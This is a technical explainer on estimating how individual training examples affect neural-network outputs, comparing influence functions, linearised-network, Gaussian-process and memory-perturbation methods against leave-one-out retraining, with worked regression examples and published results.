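An influence function starts from the trained network instead of the untrained one, and asks how the weights would respond if one example counted slightly less. Let J be the average training loss and ℓᵢ the loss on example i. Reducing the example's weight by a fraction ε changes the objective to J(w) − (ε/n)ℓᵢ(w). At the new minimum the gradient is zero, so ∇J = (ε/n)∇ℓᵢ. Differentiating both sides with respect to ε at ε = 0 gives

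H × (dw/dε) = gᵢ / n

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of J (the Hessian) and gᵢ is the gradient of ℓᵢ, both at the trained weights. Removing the example altogether means ε = 1, so extending the straight line that far gives

w₋ᵢ − w ≈ H⁻¹gᵢ / n

*Better Hessians Matter* (2025) derives the same change by increasing the example's weight in the loss and then setting the increase to −1. Multiplying the change in the network's parameters by ∇f(x)ᵀ gives the change in its output at x. Squaring the output changes and averaging them over the validation set gives an estimate of F-SI.

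The straight-line extension is approximate even in linear regression. In the three-point example, it predicts that removing C changes w by 0.222, when the true change is 0.667. For A, it predicts 0.111, when the true change is 0.133. The estimate equals the true change multiplied by one minus the leverage, so it is least accurate for the examples that matter most. F-SI is 0.062 for C and 0.015 for A, a ratio of 4 instead of 25. This ranks the two correctly but badly understates how much C stands out. The linearised-network method instead handles the deletion exactly but approximates the network.

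The derivation also assumes that the loss is strictly convex and that training has reached its minimum. Neural networks generally satisfy neither condition, and H may have no inverse. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* describes the usual fix, which is to replace H with G + λI. G is the Gauss–Newton matrix, an approximation to the curvature that never has negative eigenvalues, and the damping λ makes the sum invertible. People then apply the formula at whatever weights training ended with. *ZOIF* (2026), which presents a method for choosing language-model training data, applies the formula to a pretrained model without first bringing the gradient close to zero, and calls the result a "local influence proxy". The term is fair because the formula no longer estimates the effect of retraining when the weights are far from a minimum.

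For 800,000 weights, H has 640 billion entries, so nobody forms its inverse directly. The formula uses only the product of the inverse with a vector, and there are two common ways to compute it.

LiSSA, which Koh and Liang used when they brought influence functions to deep learning in 2017, relies on the geometric series 1/a = 1 + (1 − a) + (1 − a)² + …, which also works for suitably scaled matrices. Each term takes one multiplication by the curvature matrix, estimated from a small batch of data. The series converges slowly in directions where the loss is nearly flat. If the scaled curvature in some direction is 0.001, then 1,000 terms recover only 63% of the answer. Real networks have many such directions, so LiSSA can need thousands of steps for each vector.

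EKFAC saves time by assuming more structure. It treats each layer separately and approximates the layer's curvature by combining two much smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. For layers of equal width, storage then grows in proportion to the number of weights instead of its square. This makes influence functions practical for language models with billions of weights, but the result has a bias that extra computation doesn't remove. The 2025 paper uses EKFAC to speed up the series, which then needs only hundreds of steps.

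F-SI is hard to compute this way because the output change has to be squared separately for each input. The signed effect on the average validation loss takes only one solve, because the validation gradients can be added up first. With 1,000 validation images, F-SI takes 1,000 solves, or one for each training example if there are fewer of those. This is partly why studies that use influence functions at scale usually report changes in loss.

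### Gaussian processes

The approaches described so far follow one network from one set of starting weights. In their work on leave-one-out distinguishability, Ye and colleagues instead compute the whole distribution of outputs over random networks.

They use a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which the outputs at any set of inputs follow a joint Gaussian distribution. A network with random weights approaches such a process as its layers become infinitely wide. The process has its own kernel, K(x, x′), which is the average product of the outputs at x and x′ over random weights. (The NTK uses products of gradients instead.) Once the process has been fitted to training inputs D with labels y, the outputs at query inputs Q have

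mean = K_QD (K_DD + σ²I)⁻¹ y

covariance = K_QQ − K_QD (K_DD + σ²I)⁻¹ K_DQ

where K_QD holds the kernel values between queries and training inputs, and σ² is the assumed noise in the labels. Computing both with and without example i gives two Gaussians. For a single query with means μ and μ₋ᵢ and variances v and v₋ᵢ, the KL divergence between them is

½ [ (μ − μ₋ᵢ)² / v₋ᵢ + v / v₋ᵢ − 1 + ln(v₋ᵢ / v) ]

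If the variances are equal, only the first term remains, and it has the form of F-SI at one input. The other terms measure the change in certainty, which F-SI does not. The covariance formula contains no labels, so a wrong label can change only the first term.

The formula averages over random starts, so the choice of seed adds no noise. It also lets people prove results that would otherwise take many training runs to establish. Ye and colleagues prove that the divergence is low when the kernel is close to low rank. Kernels for ReLU, an activation function with a sharp corner at zero, are closer to low rank than kernels for smooth alternatives such as GeLU. Single examples should therefore change the outputs more in networks with smooth activations, and the same pattern appeared in experiments on networks trained by gradient descent.

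This method makes the strong assumption that the model is infinitely wide and learns by conditioning a probability distribution on the data instead of taking gradient steps. It also needs an n × n kernel and its inverse, so its computation grows with the cube of n, as it does for the linearised network.

### The memory-perturbation equation

*The Memory Perturbation Equation* (Nickl, Xu and colleagues, 2023) starts from the fact that a Bayesian posterior distribution is proportional to the prior multiplied by one factor for each example. Removing an example therefore means dividing by its factor. For Gaussians and other members of the exponential family, this division becomes a subtraction.

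For example, in the three-point regression with a flat prior and unit noise, the distribution of w has a precision (one over the variance) of Σx² = 6, and its precision times its mean is Σxy = 10. Point C contributes 4 to the first sum and 8 to the second. Subtracting these contributions leaves 2 and 2, so the mean without C is 2/2 = 1, which is exactly the value that retraining without C gives.

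Neural networks have no such exact posterior. Nickl and colleagues use an earlier result, the Bayesian learning rule, which recasts common training algorithms as repeated updates of an approximate Gaussian over the weights. Each example adds its own term to the update, and the memory-perturbation equation removes an example by subtracting its term. After some simplification, the change in the weights is

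w₋ᵢ − w ≈ S⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ(w)

where S is the matrix by which the training algorithm already rescales its gradients. In words, the estimate is the step the algorithm would take for example i alone, in reverse. For Newton's method S is the Hessian of the summed loss, and at a minimum the equation reduces to the influence function. For Adam, a popular optimiser, S comes from a running average of squared gradients. Plain gradient descent does no rescaling, so the estimate is simply the example's gradient.

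Multiplying by the output gradient gives the change in the network's output for the removed example itself:

f₋ᵢ(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ) ≈ vᵢ × eᵢ

Here eᵢ is the prediction error and vᵢ = ∇f(xᵢ)ᵀS⁻¹∇f(xᵢ) is the prediction variance, which measures how uncertain the model is at that input. In linear regression the product is exact if the variance is computed from the fit without the example. For C the error is −0.667 and the variance is 2, so removing C lowers the output by 1.333, from 3.333 to 2. The variance from that fit equals h / (1 − h), where h is the leverage, so the two factors are again those of Cook's distance.

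This score measures self-influence, whereas F-SI measures the change in outputs across a validation set. To get that change, one replaces the variance with the covariance between the outputs at x and xᵢ, ∇f(x)ᵀS⁻¹∇f(xᵢ), multiplies it by the prediction error, then squares the product and averages it over the validation set. The result closely resembles the score for the converged linearised network, which was also a prediction error multiplied by how much the label affects the outputs.

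The equation doesn't require training to have reached a minimum, so it also applies in the middle of training. Nickl and colleagues used it during training to estimate, from training data alone, how well a network would do on new data. The estimate followed the real test loss closely when the training algorithm kept a good running estimate of uncertainty, but not when they used plain gradient descent and added a diagonal curvature estimate afterwards.

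During training, the equation subtracts the example's contribution at the current weights. It doesn't redo the earlier steps without the example, so with plain gradient descent, an example that shaped the network early on gets an estimate of zero once the network fits it perfectly.

### When the validation gradient vanishes

Influence on the validation loss normally has a sign, which F-SI lacks, but in one situation the two nearly coincide. Suppose removing an example shifts the output for a validation input by δ, and the residual there was r. With half the squared error as the loss, the change in loss is

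½(r + δ)² − ½r² = rδ + ½δ²

The second term, averaged over the validation set, is exactly F-SI with σ = 1. The first term can be positive or negative. In the opening section's table of three images, the first term averaged −0.04 and the second +0.04, both without the factor of ½, so they cancelled.

For a general loss and a weight change Δ, the same expansion reads

change in validation loss ≈ g_valᵀΔ + ½ ΔᵀH_valΔ

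where g_val and H_val are the gradient and Hessian of the average validation loss. Ordinary influence functions keep only the first term, which is sensible for small changes as long as g_val is not close to zero. If the weights are at a minimum of the validation loss, g_val is zero, the signed term disappears and the quadratic term is all that remains.

Ye, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Influence Functions with Flat Validation Minima*, bring this situation about on purpose. (This is a different Ye from the one behind the Gaussian-process work.) They take a trained network and tune it further on the validation set, preferably to a flat minimum, where small changes in the weights hardly raise the loss. They then imagine adding training example i to the validation objective with a small weight ε, which moves the weights by Δ = −εH_val⁻¹gᵢ. Putting this into the quadratic term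 gives

½ε² gᵢᵀH_val⁻¹ H_val H_val⁻¹gᵢ = ½ε² gᵢᵀH_val⁻¹gᵢ

The constant is the same for every example, so the score omits it and is gᵢᵀH_val⁻¹gᵢ. *Distill on a Diet* (2026) uses the same derivation to choose data for training a small network to imitate a larger one.

Like F-SI, the validation score is a quadratic form in a weight change and can't be negative. For a linearised network with squared error, H_val is the same matrix as the F in F-SI, so equal weight changes would give equal scores up to a constant. But the weight changes differ, because the one in the validation score comes from adding the example to a network tuned on other data instead of removing it from the training set. The validation score also needs validation labels. With the cross-entropy loss that most classifiers use, H_val gives more weight to a shift in an uncertain prediction than to the same shift in a confident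 one.

These differences can change the ranking. In the three-point regression with validation points (1, 1) and (2, 4), the validation loss is lowest at w = 1.8, and H_val is 2.5. The gradients for A, B and C are then 0.8, 0.8 and −0.8, so all three points score 0.256, although C's F-SI is 25 times A's. If A is given the wrong label, −1, its score rises to 3.136 while B and C stay at 0.256. F-SI ranked C above the mislabelled point. The validation score avoids this because the bad label isn't used to choose w = 1.8. In a real network, bad labels can still affect the score, because tuning starts from weights already fitted to them. The method also needs trustworthy validation labels.

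### Storage and scale

Computing the exact effect of deleting training data requires a matrix whose size grows with the square of the dataset's size. Methods that avoid this matrix store information about the weights instead and treat the deletion as a small change. In the table, n is the number of training examples and m is the number of validation inputs. The ResNets are image-recognition networks whose names include their number of layers, and CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten classes.

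| Method | What it stores | Scale reached |
|---|---|---|
| Linearised network | An n × n kernel and an m × n kernel, for one output | 8,200 images with a pretrained ResNet-18 |
| Influence function with EKFAC | Two small matrices per layer and their correction terms | Language models with billions of weights |
| Gaussian process | An n × n kernel and the kernel values for the queries | 90 removals, checked against 4,500 small networks |
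| Memory-perturbation equation | One number per weight, or two small matrices per layer | ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 |
| Second-order validation influence | The tuned weights and one curvature value per weight | ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with human labelling errors; Llama-2-13B |

The model in the last entry, Llama-2-13B, is a language model with 13 billion weights, but Ye, Wu and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights, called LoRA adapters, on 900 examples per task. They needed curvature values only for the adapters, so the computation was smaller than the model's size suggests.

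## Tests against retraining without the example

Harutyunyan and colleagues checked their estimates against leave-one-out retraining for five networks, each trained on 1,000 images. For every training image, they measured the squared change in the outputs on 1,000 validation images by retraining and with two of the estimates, the linearised network and influence functions. They did this with and without weight decay, which here penalises moving the weights away from their starting values. Ten settings with 1,001 training runs each come to about 10,000 runs, which is feasible only because the datasets were small.

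### The 2021 comparison

The table gives the Pearson correlation between the estimated and true output changes. It is 1 if plotting one against the other gives a rising straight line, and 0 if they have no linear relationship. The first three networks distinguish fours from nines, and the two ResNets distinguish cats from dogs. The pretrained convolutional network was pretrained to recognise handwritten letters, and the ResNets were pretrained on ImageNet.

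| Network | Linearised, no decay | Influence function, no decay | Linearised, strong decay | Influence function, strong decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide network, from scratch | 0.993 | 0.920 | 0.993 | 0.990 |
| Small convolutional network, from scratch | 0.033 | 0.647 | 0.070 | 0.407 |
| Small convolutional network, pretrained | 0.875 | 0.770 | 0.974 | 0.954 |
| ResNet-18, pretrained | 0.877 | 0.530 | 0.931 | 0.753 |
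| ResNet-50, pretrained | 0.895 | 0.715 | 0.519 | 0.506 |

Without weight decay, the linearised network did better than influence functions in four of the five cases. For ResNet-18, a linear fit to the linearised network's estimates accounts for about 77% of the variation in the true changes (0.877 squared), compared with 28% for influence functions.

The exception is the small convolutional network trained from scratch, where the linearised estimates are practically unrelated to the true effects. Its layers are narrow, with between 32 and 256 units or filters each, so the individual weights have to move further to fit the data. It also trained at a higher learning rate than the pretrained version, 0.01 instead of 0.002, for the same 1,000 steps. The total number of weights doesn't explain the failure, because its layer sizes give about 770,000, close to the wide network's 800,000.

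The formula treats the kernel as fixed, but the kernel is computed from gradients, which change when the weights move far. Suppose a network has one hidden unit, f(x) = a(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂), and all three weights start at 0.1. It is trained to output 1 for the input p = (1, 0) and 0 for q = (0, 1). At the start, the kernel entry for p and q is b₁b₂ = 0.01, which is half of p's entry with itself, a² + b₁² = 0.02. A step that corrects the output for p therefore moves the output for q half as far. Training brings a and b₁ to about 1 and b₂ to about 0, so the entry for p and q falls to about 0. A small step on p then has almost no effect on the output for q, but the formula still uses the entry computed from the starting weights.

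Influence functions use gradients at the trained weights, which can reflect what the network has learned. This probably explains their result of 0.647. Similarly, pretraining helps the linearised network because a network that already recognises letters starts with useful gradients.

Weight decay should also help, because it keeps the weights near their starting values, and it did for most of the networks. But for ResNet-50, the linearised network's score fell from 0.895 to 0.519, so pretraining and weight decay together don't guarantee accurate estimates. Influence functions also dropped, to 0.506, even though they make their approximation at the trained weights, so distance from the starting weights can't be the whole explanation. Both methods did much better at estimating the size of the weight change, scoring 0.816 for the linearised network and 0.912 for influence functions. An estimate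 can get the size of the change right but its direction wrong, and the outputs depend on the direction. This could explain the low scores for ResNet-50, but not why weight decay improved the results for ResNet-18.

The comparison may also be a little unfair to influence functions. Harutyunyan and colleagues computed the inverse curvature with LiSSA, using 1,000 terms of the series on MNIST but only 50 for the ResNets, after scaling the curvature down by a factor of 1,000. Fifty terms recover only about 5% of the exact value in a direction where the curvature is 1 before scaling. Some of the gap on ResNet-18 could come from stopping the series early.

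Pearson correlation is a lenient test because it ignores errors of scale. In the three-point regression, the influence function makes C's score nine times too small and A's only about a third too small, yet the correlation over the three points is exactly 1, because A and B coincide and any two points lie on a line. Mlodozeniec and colleagues note that, in practice, some curvature approximations predict changes that correlate well with the real ones but are wrong by a large factor.

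A few large scores can also dominate the correlation. Suppose nine examples have true scores of 1 to 9 and a tenth has a score of 100, and an estimate gets the 100 right but assigns the other nine scores in reverse order. The Pearson correlation is 0.985, while the correlation between the ranks is −0.45. Harutyunyan and colleagues found that most of their examples had small scores, so a correlation of 0.88 is mainly evidence that the method finds the examples with large effects. Deleting the lowest-scoring examples requires the order of the low scores to be right, and the 2021 figures provide little evidence of that.

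### The Gaussian-process test

Ye and colleagues tested their Gaussian-process formula on self-influence. They used photographs of cars and planes from CIFAR-10 and a fully connected network. For each of 90 randomly chosen images, they compared 50 networks trained with the image and 50 trained without it, and took the difference between their average predictions for that image. (These counts come from the caption of the figure. The main text gives 50 images and 100 networks.)

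They compared three estimates with this difference: the change in the mean of the Gaussian process, an influence function, and TracIn, which sums inner products of loss gradients from several points in training. The Gaussian process had the highest correlation with retraining and needed less than a hundredth of the GPU time.

In a second test, Ye and colleagues went beyond the average prediction by using a membership inference attack, in which someone sees a model's outputs and guesses whether a particular image was in its training set. They ran the attack on the real networks and on samples from the Gaussian process, and the images that were easy to detect in one were generally easy to detect in the other. In networks trained by gradient descent, the inputs that revealed the most about a removed image were the image itself and slight alterations of it, much as the Gaussian process predicted.

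None of this checks F-SI directly. With 50 networks in each group, the difference between the averages has a standard error of about a fifth of the run-to-run standard deviation (√(2/50) = 0.2). That is precise enough for self-influence, which can be large. One image's effect on the predictions for other images is usually smaller, and could easily be too small to detect with an error of that size. Fully connected networks are also the easiest case for a theory about infinitely wide layers.

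### Do influence functions answer a different question?

By 2020, influence functions had a poor reputation in deep learning. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) compared them with leave-one-out retraining and found them often inaccurate for large networks. Ye and colleagues likewise describe the agreement as good for linear models and shallow networks but much worse for deep ones.

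Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) replied with *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* They accepted that influence functions often match retraining badly, but argued that the estimates are good approximations of something else, which they called the proximal Bregman response. For squared error, it is the set of weights w that minimises

(1/2n) Σⱼ (f_w(xⱼ) − f_s(xⱼ))² + (λ/2) ‖w − w_s‖² − (1/n) ℓᵢ(w)

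where w_s and f_s are the weights and outputs of the network as trained, and ℓᵢ is the loss on example i. The first term keeps the outputs on the training set close to what they are now, and the second keeps the weights close to their present values. The last term rewards a higher loss on example i. (For other losses, a Bregman divergence, a measure of distance derived from the loss, replaces the squared difference.) So the question is how the trained network would change if it had to do worse on one example while disturbing everything else as little as possible.

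The first two terms are at their minimum when w = w_s, whether or not training had finished. Any movement therefore comes from example i. Write Δ for the change in the weights and replace the network and the loss by their first-order approximations around w_s. The expression becomes

½ Δᵀ(G + λI)Δ − (1/n) gᵢᵀΔ

up to a constant, and its minimum is at Δ = (G + λI)⁻¹gᵢ / n. That is exactly the damped influence function from the previous section. The damping, which looked like a numerical fix for a matrix with no inverse, now has a meaning as the penalty for moving the weights.

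In linear regression fitted to convergence without a penalty, the response and leave-one-out removal are the same thing. Applied to point C in the three-point regression, the first expression gives w = 1, as retraining does. For neural networks, Bae and colleagues split the difference between retraining and the influence function into five parts:

- retraining begins from fresh weights, while the influence function starts from the trained ones
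- the damping holds the weights near their present values
- the network had not reached a minimum when training stopped
- the influence function replaces a curved response with a straight line
- the computation of the inverse is itself approximate

They found that most of the discrepancy came from the first three parts. Those parts arise because the scores and retraining measure different things, so a better calculation wouldn't remove them.

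How useful this makes influence functions depends on their purpose. Bae and colleagues argue that the proximal Bregman response can still identify influential or mislabelled examples, which seems reasonable, since it measures how much a particular trained network relies on an example. The response is less suited to dataset summarisation, because anyone who deletes data and then trains a new network from scratch wants to know the effect of retraining, and the response leaves out the factors that make retraining different.

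Mlodozeniec and colleagues offer another defence, which keeps retraining as the target. It starts from unrolled differentiation, a method that follows a training run step by step and computes how the final weights would respond if one example had counted slightly less throughout. For full-batch gradient descent, the response r changes at each step according to

r_{t+1} = (I − ηH)r_t + ηgᵢ

where H and gᵢ are the curvature of the loss and the gradient for example i at that step. The second term is the push from the example at this step. The first is what remains of the earlier pushes after the other data have partly corrected them. If the weights settle down, H and gᵢ stop changing, and r settles where r = (I − ηH)r + ηgᵢ. Rearranging gives r = H⁻¹gᵢ, the influence function again.

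The paper proves a version of this for training on random batches. The proof allows the loss to have more than one minimum, but it requires the learning rate to shrink in a suitable way and the weights to reach a local minimum, and it doesn't cover movement in directions where the loss is flat. In an experiment on a small regression dataset, the correlation between the two methods rose to about 90% late in training and was higher for smaller learning rates. These results answer the objection that influence functions make sense only for convex losses. They don't help with high-leverage examples such as C, because unrolled differentiation also estimates the effect of removing an example by extending a straight line from the effect of slightly reducing its weight.

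Work on the inverse suggests that part of the problem was numerical error. *Better Hessians Matter* found that more accurate approximations of the curvature consistently gave better influence scores, and traced most of the loss in quality to wrong eigenvalues in K-FAC, the simpler method that EKFAC corrects. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* reported significantly better attribution from the more accurate inverses that its faster series gives. These improvements suggest that influence functions measure something related to retraining, since computing them more accurately need not otherwise have improved predictions about retraining. But this evidence comes largely from predicting the outputs of networks trained on random subsets of the data, and it applies only loosely to single examples.

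### Separating the question from the calculation

When two methods rank the same examples differently, one may be inaccurate, or both may be accurate but measure different things. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) designed experiments to distinguish these cases. They describe any influence score by its specification, which consists of three choices: the behaviour the score measures (such as the loss on a test input), the intervention on the training example (removing it or changing its weight), and the training process that produces a new model after the intervention.

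Their main test used logistic regression on FashionMNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing. This model has a single best set of weights, which they could find almost exactly, so they computed each score with hardly any approximation. They trained on 20,000 pictures and ranked 1,000 of them by their effect on each of 1,000 test inputs. They then repeated the comparisons with a small convolutional network trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images.

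The table gives Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The logit is the model's raw score for the correct class, before conversion to a probability. The hard margin is the logit minus the highest raw score among the other classes.

| Choice | Rankings compared | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Loss and hard margin | 0.747 | 0.944 |
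| Behaviour | Loss and logit | 0.408 | 0.501 |
| Intervention | Removal and extra weight of 0.001 | 0.914 | −0.052 |
| Intervention | Removal and extra weight of 0.1 | 0.771 | 0.060 |
| Training process | One gradient step and five steps | 0.957 | 0.970 |
| Training process | One gradient step and the inverse Hessian | 0.043 | 0.058 |

On FashionMNIST, ranking by loss and ranking by logit put only about 70% of pairs in the same order. Both rankings are exact, so the disagreement comes only from the choice of behaviour. Agreement is lower in the last row, where a single gradient step and full re-optimisation, as the inverse Hessian describes it, agree on 52% of pairs, barely above the 50% expected by chance. A gradient step moves the parameters most in directions where the example's gradient is large, while the inverse Hessian divides by the curvature, which greatly increases the weight of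 nearly flat directions.

The linearised network's formula lies between a single gradient step and the inverse Hessian, depending on the stopping time t. Each pattern of error with eigenvalue μ contributes in proportion to (1 − e^(−ημt)) / μ. When t is small, this is roughly ηt for every pattern, as in a single gradient step. When t is large, it approaches 1/μ, as in the inverse Hessian.

In the 2021 comparison, Harutyunyan and colleagues gave the linearised network the same number of steps as the real one (1,000 for the ResNets), but the influence function assumes that training has reached a minimum. This gave the linearised network an advantage, because it estimated the effect of removing an example after the same number of steps as the retraining. The 0.530 for influence functions on ResNet-18 reflects both this mismatch and errors in the calculation, and the published figures don't show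 how much each contributed.

If the loss is an average over 20,000 examples, adding 0.1 to an example's weight is equivalent to adding 2,000 copies of it, so the resulting ranking unsurprisingly differs from the one for removal. With an added weight of 0.00001, equivalent to a fifth of a copy, τ was 0.980. Small changes in weight are therefore a good substitute for removal in logistic regression.

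On CIFAR-10 the same comparison gave values near zero. With the extra weight of 0.001, the two scores had the same sign for only 5% of examples, whereas unrelated scores would agree about half the time. This suggests that something shifted all the scores together. Perhaps the network hadn't reached a minimum after its 50 passes through the data. Re-optimising it would then lower its loss whichever example was involved, and this shared drop could hide the effects of individual examples. If so, the near-zero values reflect unfinished training as much as a difference between removing an example and giving it more weight.

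Once both scores used the same specification, Li and colleagues could measure the approximation error alone. When the behaviour was the loss or the hard margin, first-order estimates of a gradient step ranked examples well for small steps but worse as the steps grew. The estimates stayed accurate for the logit because it is linear in the weights in logistic regression. The inverse-Hessian estimate also got worse as the extra weight grew and the new optimum moved further away.

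They also proved that two behaviours give identical rankings for a given test input if one always increases with the other. This doesn't extend to F-SI, because F-SI ignores the direction of a shift in output and averages over validation inputs. Two measures that give the same ranking for every single input can still give different rankings when averaged. Most of the later papers report how accurately a method predicts changes in loss, which is therefore only indirect evidence of how accurately it predicts changes in output. In the experiments with planted errors, too, the best choice of behaviour varied with the method and the type of error.

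### One run or many

All the correlations in the 2021 table are for networks trained from the same starting point as the network used for the estimate. Training with another seed gives different true output changes, so a score that was accurate for the first network may not be for the second.

Harutyunyan and colleagues used 1,000 images of cats and dogs to measure how much their estimated scores vary with the training setup. When they changed only the random starting weights of the final layer added to a pretrained ResNet-18, the new F-SI scores had an average correlation of 0.36 with the original ones. Scores from two quite different architectures, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, correlated at about 0.45, and their lists of the ten highest-scoring images overlapped considerably. Training length mattered less, and scores for different numbers of steps were strongly correlated when the final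 layer's starting weights were held fixed.

The random final layer matters because it enters the formula twice. It determines the starting outputs, and so how far each example's output has to move to reach its label. It also multiplies the gradients of all the earlier layers, which changes the kernel. Oddly, a new final layer on the same network changes the scores more than a different architecture does. The two larger networks pass more features to their final layers (2,048 and 1,024, against 512 for ResNet-18), so perhaps the random weights average out better in those networks.

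A correlation of 0.36 is low for a score meant to describe an example. Suppose each score is the sum of a stable part set by the image and an independent random part set by the starting weights. Then about 36% of the variance is stable, and a single score correlates at about 0.6 with the average over many starts. But under the same assumption, averages over ten starts would correlate at about 0.85 with averages over ten others. The linearised estimate needs no training, so ten starts take only ten times as much compute as one.

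With actual retraining, noise is a bigger obstacle. Suppose a network's output for some input varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, and removing an example shifts its average by 0.005. With independent seeds, it takes 800 runs with the example and 800 without to reduce the standard error of the difference to 0.005, which is still as large as the effect itself. The squared difference between two single runs, one with the example and one without, would average about 0.02, of which the example would contribute 0.000025 and ordinary variation between runs the rest.

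Mlodozeniec and colleagues trained a small network to predict the strength of concrete from its ingredients and age, then retrained it with single examples removed and recorded the output for one fixed query. They compared these outputs with the predictions of unrolled differentiation. The correlation was close to zero for individual runs, but it rose as they averaged over more seeds and approached 90% with hundreds of seeds. The runs with and without an example used independent seeds, so the agreement didn't depend on matching the two training runs step by step.

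The earlier failures are therefore weaker evidence against these methods, because a method can predict the average effect of a removal well and still show no correlation with a single retraining, which is mostly noise. The result also gives a reason to doubt that Bae and colleagues' account covers every case. If the estimates always measured something other than the effect of retraining, averaging over seeds wouldn't bring the two into line. But the concrete experiment tested only unrolled differentiation, on one small network with one query. Its result applies to influence functions only to the extent that they agree with unrolled differentiation. For large networks that stop well short of a minimum, the differences Bae and colleagues identified may still matter most.

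When training is random, an example's score can be defined in at least two ways. The first is to square the change in output for each seed, using the same seed with and without the example, and average the squares. The second is to average the outputs over seeds, with and without the example, and square the difference between the two averages. The first score is always at least as large, because it equals the second plus the variance of the change across seeds. For example, if removing an image raises an output by 0.2 for half of the seeds and lowers it by 0.2 for the other half, the first score is 0.04 and the second is 0.

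F-SI from a single seed is one draw from the quantities that the first definition averages over seeds. It suits someone studying one particular network, including how that network's random start affected its reliance on an image. The average is more relevant to someone shortening a dataset that other people will use to train other networks. Whether an image is redundant depends on the image, the rest of the data, the architecture and the training procedure, and a result from one seed also depends partly on chance.

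Even an average over seeds leaves out changes in how much the networks differ from each other. Mlodozeniec and colleagues trained networks on random subsets of the concrete dataset and ranked the subsets by the change in the average output, by the change in its variance, and by the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution has to move to become the other. Of the top 10% by average, 47% were also in the top 10% by Wasserstein distance, but only 8% were in the top 10% by variance. On MNIST the figures were 54% and 11%. Two unrelated rankings would share about 10%, so one can hardly predict from the change in average output which data make training more or less repeatable. Most of the estimates they tried, including influence functions, predicted the change in variance poorly, and only unrolled differentiation predicted it well.

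## Which examples score high and low in ordinary datasets

When Harutyunyan and colleagues scored datasets they had not corrupted, most examples had a low F-SI. They suggested this may be because most examples are easy, or because most have many others like them in the training set.

In two of three image tasks, telling fours from nines and cats from dogs, the ten lowest-scoring images looked typical and easy, while the ten highest-scoring images looked odd and difficult. In the third task, recognising diseases of the cassava plant, the ten highest-scoring images tended to be closer views of telling features such as disease spots. This isn't obviously the same pattern, because a close-up of a diseased spot could be the clearest picture of the disease in the set.

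Each task had 1,000 training images, so this description is based on only 2% of them. The paper also does not report any test in which people judged how typical an image looked without knowing its score. The pattern is plausible, and several later studies found it too, but many of them also relied on researchers looking at a few of the highest- and lowest-scoring images.

The same team scored 2,000 film reviews, using a network that predicts whether a review is positive or negative. Low-scoring reviews often contained many plainly positive or negative words, while high-scoring ones were more nuanced. Longer reviews tended to score slightly lower (correlation −0.16), but length accounts for less than 3% of the variation in scores. Even this small effect may arise because each word was represented by 300 numbers, and the network received only the average of these representations across the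 review, without word order. Averaging over many words makes long reviews resemble each other.

### Rare groups and mixed sources

Comparing groups of examples is less subjective, because the dataset already records each image's group. In the cassava set, the rare classes, such as healthy plants and one disease labelled "cbb", had higher average scores than the common ones.

Harutyunyan and colleagues also tried this with a rare group that the labels didn't reveal. They trained a network to tell pets from deer, using 4,000 deer, 4,000 dogs and only 200 cats, with the dogs and cats all labelled as pets. The cats scored higher on average than the dogs, which suggests that F-SI could help people find kinds of examples that their dataset has too few of.

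A simple model shows how rarity alone could produce this result. Suppose the model has one adjustable number for each kind of animal, set to the average target of the k training images of that kind. Removing an image with residual e moves the average by e/(k − 1). If the validation set has the same proportions as the training set, the share of validation images affected is proportional to k, so the output change is roughly proportional to e²/k. With equal residuals, a cat would score about 20 times as high as a dog. But a dog with a residual 4.5 times as large would score the same as the cat, so you can't tell from an image's score alone whether it is rare or just hard to fit.

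The comparison of groups has the same weakness, because cats may be harder than dogs to tell from deer. Repeating the experiment with 4,000 cats and 200 dogs would separate the two explanations, but the paper reports only one mixture.

Another experiment compared two sources of data for reading digits. The training set had 500 images from MNIST and 500 from SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, and the validation set had the same mixture. The SVHN images scored much higher with both a pretrained ResNet-18 and a pretrained DenseNet-121. Harutyunyan and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of SVHN. House numbers are also harder to read than MNIST's neat white digits on black, which would raise their residuals.

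Removing the whole MNIST half would leave a network that had never seen handwriting, so the result doesn't show that this half was worth little. The result also depends on the validation set. Someone who only wanted to read handwriting would use a validation set of handwritten digits, which might reverse the ranking of the two sources.

### Feldman and Zhang's long tail

Feldman and Zhang made the largest early measurements on ordinary images, to test a theory Feldman had proposed a year earlier. The theory says that natural datasets have a long tail of rare kinds of example, many of which appear only once in the training set. A network that memorises the one example can recognise others of its kind later. But it can't tell a useful one-off from a mislabelled image, so it has to memorise both.

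Feldman and Zhang trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet and 4,000 each on MNIST and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes), giving each network a random 70% of the data. Each image was therefore missing from about 30% of the training sets. Its memorisation score is the difference in accuracy on that image between the networks that trained on it and those that didn't. Thousands of runs were enough because the same networks are used to score every image. For ImageNet, their error formula gives a standard deviation of at most about 0.05. The drawback is that the scores describe a dataset 30% smaller than the real one, in which a near-duplicate of the missing image is often missing too.

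About 32% of ImageNet's training images scored 0.3 or more, and 18,099 of the 50,000 in CIFAR-100 scored above 0.25. MNIST had few high scores. F-SI scores are mostly low, which is consistent with these shares because F-SI measures effects on other images.

Feldman and Zhang also measured how much each training image raised accuracy on each test image of the same class. They kept the pairs in which the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and raised accuracy on the test image by at least 15 percentage points. ImageNet had 1,641 such pairs, which included 1,462 different test images. Of these test images, 1,298 appeared in only one pair.

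Removing the training images in all 1,015 pairs from CIFAR-100 and retraining lowered test accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%. On the 888 test images in the pairs, accuracy fell from 72% to 45%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall loss. Some drop on those 888 was expected, since the experimenters chose them for their dependence on the removed images. Accuracy on the other 9,112 test images barely changed, which is more surprising. This is good evidence that some memorised examples help with a few similar cases and have almost no other effect.

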